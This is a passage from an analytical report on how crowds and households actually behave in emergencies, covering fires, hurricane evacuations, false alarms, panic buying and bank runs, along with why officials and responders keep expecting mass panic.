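Something similar apparently happened at the Beverly Hills Supper Club. US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky* reproduces a newspaper chronology that summarises a grand jury's August 1978 report on the fire. The jury blamed the victims' "panic", but it also found that people in the Cabaret Room, "even though notified to evacuate, failed to react and remained seated" until they could see for themselves that they had to go, which was too late for some of them. The second finding describes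 underreaction, and Clarke likewise thinks more people would have got out if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner.

The diners were not the only ones who were slow. Young's timeline of the evening, which combines police statements with the fire investigators' report, runs roughly as follows:

- **8:45 to 8:50 pm:** staff discover the fire in the Zebra Room, an empty function room.
- **9:01 pm:** somebody at the front desk calls the emergency services.
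- **9:04 pm:** the local fire department arrives.
- **9:06 pm:** an employee, Walter Bailey, goes on stage in the Cabaret Room and tells the audience to leave.
- **9:20 pm:** fire has engulfed the room, and nobody else will get out unaided.

On these figures, 16 to 21 minutes passed between the discovery of the fire and the announcement, which left the audience about 14 minutes to get out. Firefighters arrived before people in the most crowded room knew anything was wrong. The times are uncertain, and witnesses put the announcement anywhere between 8:45 and 9:10. Some diners stayed seated after the warning and may have lost a minute or two, which could easily have been fatal in a room holding almost twice its approved number. But if the times are even roughly right, more time was lost before the warning than after it.

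*Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters* reviews the supper club fire, four other fires and the Hillsborough crush, and finds a pattern of delay in warning the public.

Fires can leave much less time than this. In 2003, stage fireworks set light to the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, and 100 people died. Everyone who survived was outside within three minutes of ignition. The crowd had seen fireworks at earlier shows, so people took some time to realise that these flames were not part of the performance. Young describes a simulation of the fire by Galea and colleagues, the first version of which produced 180 deaths. When the modellers gave everyone 15 more seconds to escape by starting the fire later, the number fell to 84. They made this change to match the real toll, so the result is not independent evidence of how long people hesitated. It does suggest that in a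 fire this fast, a pause of a few seconds can decide whether dozens of people live.

Mawson says the same of disasters in general. People who face a threat together often delay flight for so long that they endanger their lives. Drury and colleagues cite evidence that 15 percent of people "freeze" in emergencies. This suggests that paralysis is not entirely a myth, but it can't explain why whole rooms of people are slow to leave.

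Hurricanes unfold over days, so people have time to decide, but some still stay after officials tell them to go. When Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered the whole city to leave. Common estimates are that 80 to 90 percent of residents did, but tens of thousands of people stayed. Many of them had no car or nowhere to go, so it would be wrong to say they all underreacted. It would also be wrong to say this of the third of residents who stayed in their own homes during Hurricane Carla, since officials had not told all of them to leave.

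Because of such differences, knowing what distinguishes people who leave is more useful than a single figure for the share who stay. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (2016), Shih-Kai Huang, Michael Lindell and Carla Prater pooled 38 studies of how households responded to real hurricanes and 11 of how people said they would respond to hypothetical ones. Households were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, could see the storm building or their neighbours leaving, or expected the storm to harm them badly. Demographic characteristics such as age and income had weaker effects.

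Whether people leave seems to depend much more on what they have heard and seen than on what sort of people they are. Officials issue their firmest warnings where the danger is greatest, and people there might have left anyway, so the review probably overstates how much warnings achieve. But its results are the opposite of what we would expect if people were always about to flee and officials had to restrain them.

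### When staying put is reasonable

An office worker who hears a fire alarm has usually heard it before, and there was usually no fire. She may finish her email before she leaves, which isn't obviously foolish.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that one fire alarm in 500 is real, that walking out takes an office worker 15 minutes, and that ignoring the alarm in a real fire gives her a one in 100 chance of dying. Each alarm she ignores then carries a one in 50,000 chance of death. If 50,000 workers each walked out once, they would lose about 17 months between them and save one life. That is worth the time, so she should leave even though 499 alarms in 500 are false. If only one alarm in 50,000 were real, saving one life would take about 143 years of people's time, which is longer than the life they would save, so she could reasonably stay at her desk.

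False alarms are therefore usually not a good enough reason to stay, unless the alarm is very unreliable. Besides leaving or staying, people can look for a second sign of danger, such as smoke or a colleague putting on her coat. This is sensible if the danger develops slowly and the second sign is informative, but neither was true at the supper club. Smoke was a poor sign of fire there because people smoked freely in restaurants at the time. Customers in the main dining room had complained about smoke at 7:00 and 7:30 pm, more than an hour before the fire started.

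Even instructions from staff could be confusing. Young reports that after one couple sat down in the main dining room, a busser told them to leave, their server told them to sit, and then the same server told them to leave. The couple followed each instruction.

Looking at other people is a particularly risky way to check for danger. If everyone in a room waits to see whether anyone else is worried, they all see calm faces and conclude that there is no danger. Latané and Darley demonstrated this effect in 1968 by filling a room with smoke while people sat in it. According to Young, a 2016 experiment by Kinateder and Warren found that bystanders could lead participants either to ignore a fire alarm or to leave. One person leaving may do more than the alarm to get others out.

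### How far to trust this evidence

The people who could tell us most about a deadly crowd are often dead, so interviews with survivors of a fire might miss panic among those who died. Young relates that when the warning came at the supper club, the orchestra's string players left at once, but the brass players were slower and died. Nobody could ask the brass players why they delayed. Perhaps they worried less about heat damage to their instruments, or perhaps it mattered that they were all men and the string players were all women.

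For this reason, evidence that does not depend on survivors is especially valuable. After the 1987 escalator fire at King's Cross underground station in London, Donald and Canter reconstructed the victims' actions and found that they had behaved much like the survivors. At the supper club, the medical examiner attributed all the deaths to smoke inhalation and carbon monoxide. If people had trampled one another to death at the exits, he should have found crushed bodies. A fatal stampede therefore looks very unlikely, although he performed only a limited number of autopsies, and pushing could still have slowed the queues and left people in the smoke for longer.

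Survivors may also make their own behaviour sound better than it was. Of the 21 people interviewed in *Everyone for themselves*, six said that another survivor had been selfish towards them, but only one admitted to having been selfish. The researchers reply that if people were mainly trying to look good, those who felt little unity with the crowd should have claimed just as much helping as those who felt a lot, and they didn't. They also point out that few people have a reason to lie about whether there was a queue. These are good reasons to doubt that survivors were boasting, but weaker reasons to trust their memories. One interviewee was recalling a hotel fire from 1971, and the researchers themselves say that such interviews are much better at showing what survivors perceived than what happened.

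I would add no weight to agreement among researchers who have already decided that panic does not occur.

Young read all 344 police statements in Johnson's archive, which could have been an excellent test of whether people panicked. But she assumed from the start that "group panic does not exist in evacuation scenarios" and recorded roles, routes and exits instead. Her work provides a lot of evidence about who helped whom, but almost none about whether anyone panicked. The police mostly asked about the events of the day and the club's safety measures.

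Even studies that look for panic depend on researchers' judgments. Drury and colleagues rightly complain that people often label behaviour "panic" only after the event, but researchers can also decide in hindsight that it was not panic. When survivors speak of mass panic and researchers decide that they meant fear, the claim that panic is rare rests partly on that decision. It would help if people who did not know the hypothesis classified the behaviour from video and counted shoving and abandonment separately from screaming and running.

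The choice of which emergencies to study probably makes panic look more common than it is. Researchers and journalists mostly study disasters in which many people died, and rarely cover events such as an office evacuation in which everyone got out safely. If panic is hard to find even in the deadliest fires and crushes, it should be rarer still across all emergencies.

The finding that crowds usually stay orderly while they still have a way out is fairly secure, because the interviews, the accident testimony and the physical evidence all support it. The finding that people often leave late is also fairly secure, and rests partly on recorded times and on surveys of thousands of households. It is much less certain how people behave in the last minute or two, when the smoke has reached the room and most of those still inside will not get out, because there are few witnesses and they were the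 people nearest the door.

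## When people react more than the danger warrants

About a hundred people died in September 2005 while evacuating from Hurricane Rita, far more than the storm killed directly. Heat, illness and road accidents killed most of them, and there is little sign that panic killed anyone. So an official can accept what disaster researchers say about panic and still worry that a warning will prompt too many people to leave at once, which can cause deaths even when everyone is calm and considerate.

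### Leaving from far outside the danger area

On 30 March 1979, two days after a cooling failure badly damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people. In *Three Mile Island Telephone Survey*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Cynthia Flynn (1979) estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, including about a third of those 10 to 15 miles away. A bank teller in Shrewsbury, 40 miles from the plant, recalled customers withdrawing cash with their cars already packed. One showed him a diamond necklace she had bought because she expected to die before the bill arrived.

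Geographers call departures from outside the advised area an "evacuation shadow". At Three Mile Island, the shadow was very large. The average radiation dose to people near the plant turned out to be smaller than the dose from a chest X-ray, but the people who left could not have known that. On the Friday morning, senior Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommended an evacuation based on fragmentary and partly wrong information. The governor told people within ten miles to stay indoors, and about two hours later advised some of them to leave. Over the weekend, experts disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode.

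The advice also gave other people a reason to leave. If a four-year-old is in danger five miles from the plant, the parents of a six-year-old living six miles away can reasonably wonder whether their child is safe. When Flynn asked households why they had left, allowing them to give several reasons, 83 percent said that the information was confusing, and 76 percent said that they wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation, which meant trying to leave before the roads filled up.

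Families packed, drove away and mostly stayed with friends or relatives, so "mass panic" is a poor description of the evacuation. Some people were very frightened, but Flynn's survey gives no reason to think they stopped caring about one another.

Hurricane Rita better supports officials' fear of overreaction, because the evacuation itself was deadly. Rita approached the Texas coast less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and forecasters expected it to strike near Houston as a very powerful storm. At least 2.5 million people left the region, many of them from inland neighbourhoods that the sea could not reach. Some sat in traffic for a day or more, in temperatures close to 38°C, and many ran out of fuel. Published counts of evacuation deaths range from about 90 to 107, including 23 people from a home for the elderly who died when their bus caught fire near Dallas. Rita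 then turned and came ashore near the Louisiana border. In the National Hurricane Center's report on the storm, Knabb, Brown and Rhome (2006) attributed seven deaths directly to it.

A Houston family who left a sturdy house on high ground probably did more than the danger called for, though this wasn't foolish given the forecast and what they had just watched happen in New Orleans. But their car slowed down everybody behind them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a city's roads can carry 50,000 people an hour inland, and that a hurricane is 36 hours away. The million people who live where the sea will flood could all get out in 20 hours if they had the roads to themselves. If 1.5 million people from safer neighbourhoods set off at the same time, only 1.8 million of the 2.5 million will get away before the storm arrives. If the two groups are evenly mixed along the road, 280,000 of the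 700,000 people still in their cars will be people who needed to leave, even though nobody has panicked.

### Crowds that run from false alarms

Crowds occasionally run when there is no danger. Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched a decade of British news coverage and found 126 false alarms. They could confirm that groups of people ran in 26 of these. The triggers included an overheating laptop and a menu board that fell over with a bang.

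Running injured 19 people in those 26 incidents, 16 of them on a single afternoon. The fights, exploding batteries, gas and car crash that set off the alarms injured 47. Pushing, trampling and other competitive behaviour appeared in fewer than half of the incidents, and more often in the written news stories than in the videos. Newspapers tend to ignore a false alarm if nobody runs, so flight is probably rarer than 26 in 126.

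On the afternoon of 24 November 2017, a false alarm on and around Oxford Street in London led to 16 injuries. Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed it in *Explaining a Collective False Alarm*, using videos, news reports, social media posts and interviews with 39 people who were there. Two men fought on a crowded underground platform, and some people thought they heard gunshots. Somebody pressed an emergency button, and an announcement told passengers to leave the station. People on the street saw them running out, and flight spread in waves to places 0.8 miles away. Police received about 600 reports of gunfire, found no attacker, and stood down after roughly an hour and a half.

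Barr and colleagues explain the running in two steps. The first comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from noise. A shopper who hears a bang might mistakenly run from a dropped tray or ignore a gunshot, and she can make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often. Britain had suffered five prominent terrorist attacks that year, four of them in London, and 36 of the 39 interviewees said they had been aware of earlier attacks. It therefore made sense for them to treat a weaker signal as a threat.

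In the second step, people infer danger from other people's fear. About half of the interviewees first noticed something was wrong when they saw people running. Most pieced together several signs, such as the running, rumours and the recent attacks, rather than simply copying the runners. One man still wanted to know what was going on after a woman with blood on her face told him to run. Many of the 25 who saw police officers took their presence as strong confirmation of a threat. The police were there because people had reported gunfire, but to someone on the pavement they looked like independent evidence of an attack.

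The earlier review supports the first step. False alarms peaked in 2017, when terrorists killed more people in Britain than in any other year of the decade. False alarms showed no similar rise after a far-right gunman and bomber killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, which Barr and colleagues attribute to British people not seeing themselves as his targets. But they drew these conclusions by comparing yearly totals on graphs, and ten years is a short series. The interviews have other weaknesses, since they took place more than four years after the event and people who had run from nothing had an obvious motive to make running sound reasonable.

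By the behavioural definition, most of the people who ran on Oxford Street did not panic. They were afraid, but they looked for information, and some stopped to help people who had fallen. However, six interviewees mentioned pushing, especially at doorways, and one reported that somebody had been trampled. People also helped one another less consistently than after the 2005 London bombings. Barr and colleagues think this was because people had no shared idea of where the danger was, and any stranger might have been the attacker. This fits their view that strangers help one another when they feel they are in the same danger, and it suggests that people may help less when the danger is vague.

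In a far worse false alarm, in Turin in June 2017, a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunfire and fled. Three people died and more than a thousand were hurt. The flight began in a fairly enclosed square, so people may have fallen and been unable to get up even if nobody meant to push them. The casualty figures don't measure how many people panicked, but the incident shows that a mistaken belief in danger can kill people in a dense crowd, which is much of what officials fear.

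### Empty shelves without hoarders

In March 2020 shoppers in many countries cleared supermarkets of toilet paper, pasta and soap. Newspapers called this panic buying and printed photographs of overloaded trolleys.

O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, checked this picture against the purchase records of a large panel of British households. Demand for goods that keep well did jump in the days before the first lockdown, but mainly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount a household took home on each trip rose only slightly.

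Shops can run out of a product when people buy only their usual amount but buy it early. Suppose each of the 10,000 households in a town buys one pack of toilet paper a fortnight. The shops sell about 5,000 packs a week and stock 7,000 to be safe. If every household buys its usual pack in the same week, the shops run out and 3,000 households go without.

A household that hears in advance about a rush on toilet paper loses a little cupboard space if it buys today, but could end up with none if it waits and the shelves are bare. Buying today is the better choice, even for someone who knows that the factories are working normally and that there would be plenty if everyone else shopped as usual. An official who announces that there is no shortage may therefore be believed and still fail to stop the rush, because shoppers also have to believe that others won't join it. Limits on how many packs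 each customer can buy won't help much either if most customers only want one.

The heavy buying was not panic, although there were a few fights in the aisles. Whether it was an overreaction depends on what each shopper expected. It hurt people who could not get to the shops early, such as nurses coming off long shifts. Buying up masks was more serious because hospitals needed them too.

### A survey that reports public panic

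Wei, Xu and Xu (2024) surveyed people in China between 23 February and 25 March 2020 and report "exceptionally intense and authentic public panic" in *The manifestation and causes of public panic in the early stage*. If they are right, the claim that people rarely panic has a large exception.

The researchers sent an online questionnaire through their own social networks, mostly in and around the eastern city of Xuzhou, and analysed 376 replies. The questions covered what they call panic consciousness, panic attitudes and panic behaviour.

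"Panic consciousness" referred to feelings. When asked whether the epidemic had made them feel panic, 39 percent of respondents chose one of the two strongest answers and 31 percent chose one of the two weakest. Wei and colleagues describe the average as middling, which is hard to reconcile with their summary. "Panic attitudes" included support for closing off neighbourhoods and workplaces, which 76 percent favoured. They also included the belief that the community was handling the epidemic well, which is a strange sign of panic because it expresses confidence in the authorities.

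The four questions about behaviour matter most here, but they failed a common test of whether survey items measure the same thing. They were about whether people should stock up on masks, rush to buy medicines that might be useful, isolate themselves and pass on news to their families. Their score on the test, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.345, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Wei and colleagues dropped the four items from further analysis. Even with a better score, the items would not have measured panic, since wearing a mask and staying at home were sensible precautions that the authorities were asking people to take.

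The study is reasonable evidence that many people in one part of China were frightened, although we can't estimate how many from a sample recruited through friends of friends. It has no data on whether frightened people abandoned or harmed others. It also can't support the claim that panic spread rapidly, because each person answered only once.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Bank runs are a clear example of an overreaction that makes sense for each person who joins in. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, gives the standard explanation. A bank promises depositors their money whenever they ask, but it has lent most of it to people who will repay it slowly. If the bank needs cash quickly, it must sell those loans for less than they are worth.

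Suppose 100 people have each deposited £100 in a bank. The bank's loans will bring in £11,000 in a year, but would fetch only £6,000 today. If everyone waits, each depositor gets £110, so the bank is sound. If everyone tries to withdraw today, the first 60 in the queue get their £100 and the other 40 get nothing.

A depositor who expects the others to wait should wait too, because she will get £110 instead of £100. If she expects them all to run, she should run too, since running gives her a 60 percent chance of getting her money and waiting gives her none. But she should also run if she expects just 13 others to. If 12 withdraw, the bank has to sell a fifth of its loans to pay them, and the rest will bring in £8,800, which is exactly £100 for each of the 88 who waited. With any more withdrawals, those who wait get less than £100.

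A sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, even if all of them are calm, well informed and calculating correctly. The incentives resemble those at an exit when people believe there is too little time for everyone to get out. An important difference is that people in a smoky corridor can see and hear the strangers they push past, which may restrain them, while someone moving money by phone never sees the depositor who will be left with nothing.

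Depositors who rush to withdraw their savings have often had good reason to. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, and savers queued outside its branches the next morning. British deposit insurance then covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000, so a saver with £30,000 in the bank stood to lose £2,800 if it failed. Television showed orderly lines of people, many of them elderly. Three days later the government guaranteed the deposits, and the queues disappeared.

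### Whether silence would have prevented the harm

Bank runs provide the best argument for official silence. Unlike a warning about a dam, a warning that a bank may fail can cause the failure. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on the sale of investments and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after that. The announcement started the run even though it was specific, consistent and accurate.

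Even so, silence would not have recovered the bank's losses. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers would have had the same reason to run whenever they found out. Deposit insurance works better than secrecy because savers who will get their money back anyway gain nothing by withdrawing it first.

In the other cases, official silence looks much less useful. Nobody could have kept Hurricane Rita secret, and people in Houston had seen Katrina's damage to New Orleans on television. Shoppers in March 2020 could see the gaps on the shelves. On Oxford Street and in Turin, officials hadn't warned of an attack, so they had no warning to withhold. Officials could only have supplied better information sooner. On Oxford Street, people hiding in basements searched social media because shop staff knew no more than they did.

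However, if recent attacks make people quicker to run, campaigns that urge them to be vigilant about terrorism in general may do the same. Barr and colleagues accept this risk but recommend that governments keep informing the public, partly because concealing a threat can damage trust. They also argue that much of the distress on Oxford Street came from not knowing what or where the danger was. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they did not study a similar crowd that had this information.

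Three Mile Island is the clearest case of bad information making an overreaction larger. The confusion that most evacuees complained about came from the utility's early reassurances, the NRC's mistaken recommendation and advice that changed within hours. Communications improved once the NRC's Harold Denton arrived at the plant and became the single official source. Even clear advice from the start might not have kept everyone at home, because many people thought the situation was dangerous, and a damaged reactor is frightening even when it is explained well.

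When Hurricane Ike threatened Houston in 2008, officials told people in specific postcodes to leave and everyone else to stay put, and traffic flowed much better than it had for Hurricane Rita in 2005. Ike was a weaker storm at the time, and people remembered the traffic jams during Rita, so the instructions probably explain only part of the improvement. But they told inland families who was in serious danger and who was not, which a softened warning would have left out.

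How much an official should worry about overreaction depends on the protective action she asks people to take. Roads, exits, masks and a bank's cash are all limited, so each person who uses more than the danger warrants may leave less for someone else. But if she tells one town to boil its drinking water and people in the next town boil theirs too, they waste some time and fuel without making anyone else worse off.

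## Why officials expect panic

Many officials expect mass panic, not just jammed roads and empty shelves. The belief is older than the research that contradicts it.

### From Le Bon to the atomic bomb

Gustave Le Bon gave the idea its most influential form in *The Crowd*, published in 1895, when many French readers still remembered the Paris Commune of 1871. He argued that a person in a crowd feels anonymous, catches emotions from the people around him and accepts whatever they suggest, so even an educated man behaves like a savage. His evidence was mostly anecdotes, many of them about the French Revolution.

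Le Bon's most important claim for warnings is that people catch emotions from each other. If fear spreads this way, one terrified person could panic a whole town, so an official has a reason to keep bad news even from people who would take it calmly.

In the 1930s British planners expected bombing to cause widespread panic. According to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a group of London psychiatrists advised in 1938 that air raids might cause three psychiatric casualties for every physical one. Based on the government's forecasts, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and similar conditions within six months. When the bombers came in 1940, far fewer patients appeared.

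American planners still made a similar forecast about atomic war. Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration, suggested in a 1953 magazine article, "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?", that mass panic could do more damage than the bomb. Much of the early disaster research got its funding because of worries like his, and it found little panic. Irving Janis's *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951) had already reported little panic among the Japanese after the atomic attacks.

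The sponsors expected panic, so these researchers were probably not telling them what they wanted to hear. But planners could accept the findings and still fear panic after a nuclear attack, because a hydrogen bomb would kill far more people than a tornado and nobody could check how the survivors would behave.

### What surveys of officials have found

In *Local Offices of Emergency Preparedness (LEMA) Belief in Disaster Mythology* (1993), Fischer and Drain surveyed local emergency management directors in one midwestern US state. Fifty-four (61 percent) replied. They averaged 65 percent on a test of knowledge about disasters, which Fischer and Drain equate to a D. They did better than their predecessors had about 15 years earlier and knew that survivors usually help one another, but they still expected citizens to panic. Directors with more education, training and experience tended to score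 higher. Training may not have caused the higher scores, since directors who are curious about disasters probably also take more courses.

A much larger survey gives less reason for optimism about training. In early 2024, Alkalai Tavori and Adini (*Unraveling myths*, 2024) asked 516 Israeli police officers, firefighters and ambulance workers and 504 members of the public how far they agreed with 25 statements about disasters. The researchers classed 19 of the statements as misconceptions. The table gives the share who agreed strongly or very strongly with some of the statements.

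| Statement | First responders | Public |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb alert causes panic | 92.4% | 83.9% |
| Panic is common during disasters | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| A fire alert causes panic | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| People behave selfishly in evacuations | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Panic spreads rapidly | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Giving minimal information reduces panic | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Looting is common | 53.1% | 52.6% |
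| Disasters involve a lot of violence | 32.4% | 29.6% |
| Disasters increase solidarity | 84.5% | 74.8% |

Responders probably expect panic about as much as the public does. More responders than members of the public agreed that panic is common, but the average answers on the five-point scale were almost identical, at 4.18 for responders and 4.15 for the public. Responders agreed with an average of 13.1 of the 19 misconceptions and the public with 12.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

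The 90 percent figure probably overstates how many responders believe in the panic myth. The researchers told respondents to think of emergencies with limited time to flee, when panic is most plausible. Many respondents may also have used "panic" to mean fear. The survey took place less than four months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the researchers recruited responders by asking participants to pass the questionnaire on, so the sample may not be typical.

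Still, loose language doesn't fully explain the answers about selfishness. The share of responders who agreed that people evacuate selfishly and the share who agreed that disasters increase solidarity add up to 165 percent, so at least 65 percent must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent if people save themselves first and help each other afterwards. Alkalai Tavori and Adini likewise think that responders are most mistaken about the first stage of an emergency and more realistic about what comes later.

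Belief in panic varies between countries. *Disaster myths among disaster response professionals and the source of such misconceptions* (Nogami, 2018) compared 401 Japanese disaster professionals with 600 lay people and found that both groups believed five common myths to some extent. The professionals worked for municipal governments, and more than half had responded to a disaster. According to the Israeli team's summary, they believed in panic less than the public did, but the effect was small: a correlation of 0.15, so being a professional accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in belief. The professionals did a little better than the public on looting, much better on the myth that donated goods of any kind help after a disaster, and no better on the belief that survivors are too dazed to act. Nogami and Yoshida (2014) had earlier found the same five myths among 300 Japanese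 participants.

Answers also depend on which part of the myth researchers ask about. In a 2013 survey by Drury, Novelli and Stott, British police neither agreed nor disagreed that mass panic occurs, but The Psychologist reports that they thought fear and rumours spread like a contagion. David Alexander's 2007 study of misconceptions in the United States and Italy supplied 11 of the Israeli questions. It was mainly about teaching, so it is weaker evidence about officials who issue warnings.

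In a German study, Lorenz, Schulze and Voss (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 1,006 Berlin residents. Alkalai Tavori and Adini report that 62 percent expected most people to panic in a disaster, but at most 11 percent thought they would panic themselves. Many respondents must be wrong about either themselves or their neighbours. Evidence from real emergencies suggests that most of the error is about the neighbours, although people do flatter themselves. The German rescue professionals in the study thought panic was rare but infectious, and they planned for it.

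### German officials and the 2009 flu pandemic

Hall and Wolf (2019), in *Whose crisis?*, analysed 26 interviews with 31 people in Germany whose work involved pandemics, including hospital staff, public health officials, ambulance officers and managers of power companies. The interviews took place between 2012 and 2015, after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Every group worried in some way that the public would panic.

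A public health official who had worked on the first draft of a German pandemic plan said that in 2009 planners had anticipated riots and raids on vaccine shipments, and had considered whether vaccination sites needed police protection. Hall and Wolf compare this to fictional scenes of people pillaging pharmacies, and note that not all the behaviour their interviewees associated with panic occurred during the pandemic.

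Few Germans wanted the pandemic vaccine, so there was little reason to steal it. Only about 8 percent had it. The government had ordered a version without certain additives for the armed forces and members of the government, and people began to talk of one vaccine for VIPs and a worse one for commoners. A doctor's email claiming that the public's vaccine caused Gulf War Syndrome circulated nationally. An ambulance officer recalled that his staff became reluctant to have flu vaccinations.

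The official who planned for a raid seems to have been doing more than guarding against an unlikely event. She described the public in 2009 as extremely afraid, and thought that "hysteria" would be hard to control. The planning alone would not prove that she thought a raid was likely, because a guard can be worth hiring even when the risk is small. If a van carries vaccine worth €100,000 and a guard costs €200 a trip (the figures are invented), the guard is worth hiring if he prevents a theft on more than one trip in 500.

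Other interviewees used "panic" for much milder behaviour. A hospital clinician who wanted to keep panic low paused to ask what panic was, and settled on "the fear in the population". He worried that frightened people who were not ill would fill the hospitals, and that staff would stay at home because their families begged them to. Either could do serious harm, but people can do both without losing their ordinary concern for others. Staff who stay at home, for example, may be acting out of concern for their families.

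Hall and Wolf's interviews also show that someone can expect panic and still favour telling people more. Many of the health workers thought panic came from ignorance. One official had surveyed airport passengers and staff travelling to or from Mexico at the start of the pandemic and concluded that people who knew more were less afraid and reacted more sensibly.

### News, films and survivors' stories

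Clarke blames the belief partly on films such as *Armageddon*, in which people climb over friends and strangers to save themselves, and on journalists who are quick to report panic. Journalists may expect to find it, since *Hurricane Georges*, a report on the 1998 storm, lists media staff among those who believe in panic flight, along with ordinary citizens and disaster responders.

News could mislead an official even if every story were accurate. Suppose people panic in 5 of a country's 1,000 emergency evacuations each year, and newspapers cover all 5 but only 20 of the others. Someone who learns about evacuations from newspapers will think people panic in one out of five, when the true figure is one in 200.

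A vivid anecdote can also lead officials to expect panic. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, notes that people often use isolated anecdotes to prove that chaos is universal in disasters. The risk communication consultants Sandman and Lanard (2003) give an example in *Fear of Fear*. After reports that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apple trees, might cause cancer, a mother ran after her child's school bus to get an apple out of the lunchbox. Risk managers seized on the story as proof that the public panics, but she was only one parent, and she put herself in slight danger and nobody else at risk.

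If news and films were the main source of officials' belief in panic, officials who relied on them more should believe in more myths. Nogami's 2018 study tested this and found that the mass media were associated with all five myths among lay people, but with only one among professionals. *Negative misconceptions about disaster behaviour through availability cascades* (Nogami, 2019) examined secondhand information again, along with anxiety, and according to the Israeli team found no significant support for either as an explanation. These results are evidence against the media being the main source for professionals. They can't rule it out, because people are poor judges of where their beliefs came from, and a fire chief may credit his training for a belief he got from disaster films.

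Professionals also hear about panic from survivors, who often use the word to describe how they felt. Clarke quotes a construction worker who was on the 34th floor of the World Trade Center's North Tower when the plane hit. The worker described the scene in the stairwell as "a mass panic". Yet almost everyone below the floors the planes struck got out alive, which would have been very difficult if people had been fighting on the stairs.

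This may help explain why experience does little to correct the belief. In the Israeli survey, 63 percent of people with direct experience of a disaster agreed with at least 13 of the 19 misconceptions, compared with 62 percent of people without it. Alkalai Tavori and Adini suggest that responders need prompt feedback to learn from experience, and that without it they interpret what they see to fit what they already expect. A firefighter who sees a crying woman run out of a building may remember her as someone who panicked, and never learn that she had just helped a neighbour down the stairs. The explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure how much feedback responders received.

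### Who benefits from the belief

Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, offers a political explanation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many organisations wanted a larger role in managing crises within the United States, including the information technology industry, the intelligence and defence establishment, and security think tanks. The panic myth suited them because, if the public is fragile, experts should make the plans and ordinary people should stay out of the way. Tierney thinks it is not a coincidence that the myth spread at that time.

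Blaming panic after a disaster can also shield the people responsible from scrutiny. Clarke describes a stadium disaster in Ghana in 2001 in which about 130 people died. Police had fired tear gas into a crowd of some 30,000, and the exits were locked. Attributing the deaths to a "stampede" can draw attention away from the police and whoever locked the exits.

Tierney also writes that these organisations are generally unfamiliar with research on disasters, so she isn't necessarily accusing them of bad faith. They could sincerely believe something that happens to suit them. The bigger weakness in her argument is that having a motive to believe something doesn't show that the motive caused the belief. Disaster sociologists also gain influence if officials accept that the public is capable and that planners should consult sociologists, but this doesn't make the sociologists wrong.

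If interests were the main cause, people whose jobs depend most on public disorder should believe the myths most strongly. The Israeli results are mixed. Eighty-nine percent of responders agreed that disasters require massive law enforcement, compared with 78 percent of the public. But only 8 percent of police agreed with 17 or more of the 19 misconceptions, compared with 14 percent of ambulance workers and 16 percent of firefighters. The differences between the services may be due to chance, and the misconceptions cover much besides disorder. Still, there is no sign that the police, who have the most to gain from fear of disorder, are the most mistaken. Interests may better explain which beliefs organisations repeat in public and write into plans than what their employees think.

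### When the people in charge are frightened

People almost always accuse the general public, rather than those in charge, of panicking. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, an idea now known as elite panic. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as an explanation.

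If elites can cause panic, that would help explain why they still expect it, because an official who hides a danger could produce the behaviour she expected. Sandman and Lanard say that the only genuine panics they know of during the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS took place in China, where the government had suppressed the truth and people relied on rumour. But they do not describe what people did, so it is hard to tell whether it was panic as this report defines it.

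The claim that elites themselves panic uses the word too loosely. Two days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered most of the city's police to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. This was probably a terrible decision, and he may have made it out of fear. But he did not flee, and he presumably thought he was protecting people. Researchers who object to saying that shoppers panic when they buy too much pasta should use the word just as strictly for officials.

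Sandman and Lanard describe a related problem, "panic panic", in which officials feel panicky because they wrongly think the public is about to panic. They suggest that the main cause is projection, in which people disown a feeling and attribute it to others. Their evidence includes emails that officials sent them after hours during crises. Some officials wrote that they had no idea what they were doing, then got some sleep and held excellent press conferences the next day. Others wrote that everyone was panicking, then told reporters that the public was irrational. These officials cited empty shops as proof of panic when people were staying at home, and crowded shops when people were stocking up.

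Projection is very hard to refute, because an official who admits to being frightened supports the idea that crises frighten officials, and one who says she is calm may be suppressing her fear. Researchers could test it fairly by measuring officials' stress early in a crisis and then asking them to judge the same video of a crowd. If officials are projecting, those who are under great strain but deny it should see more panic than the rest. Sandman and Lanard offer no such test, and the emails come only from officials who chose to write to them.

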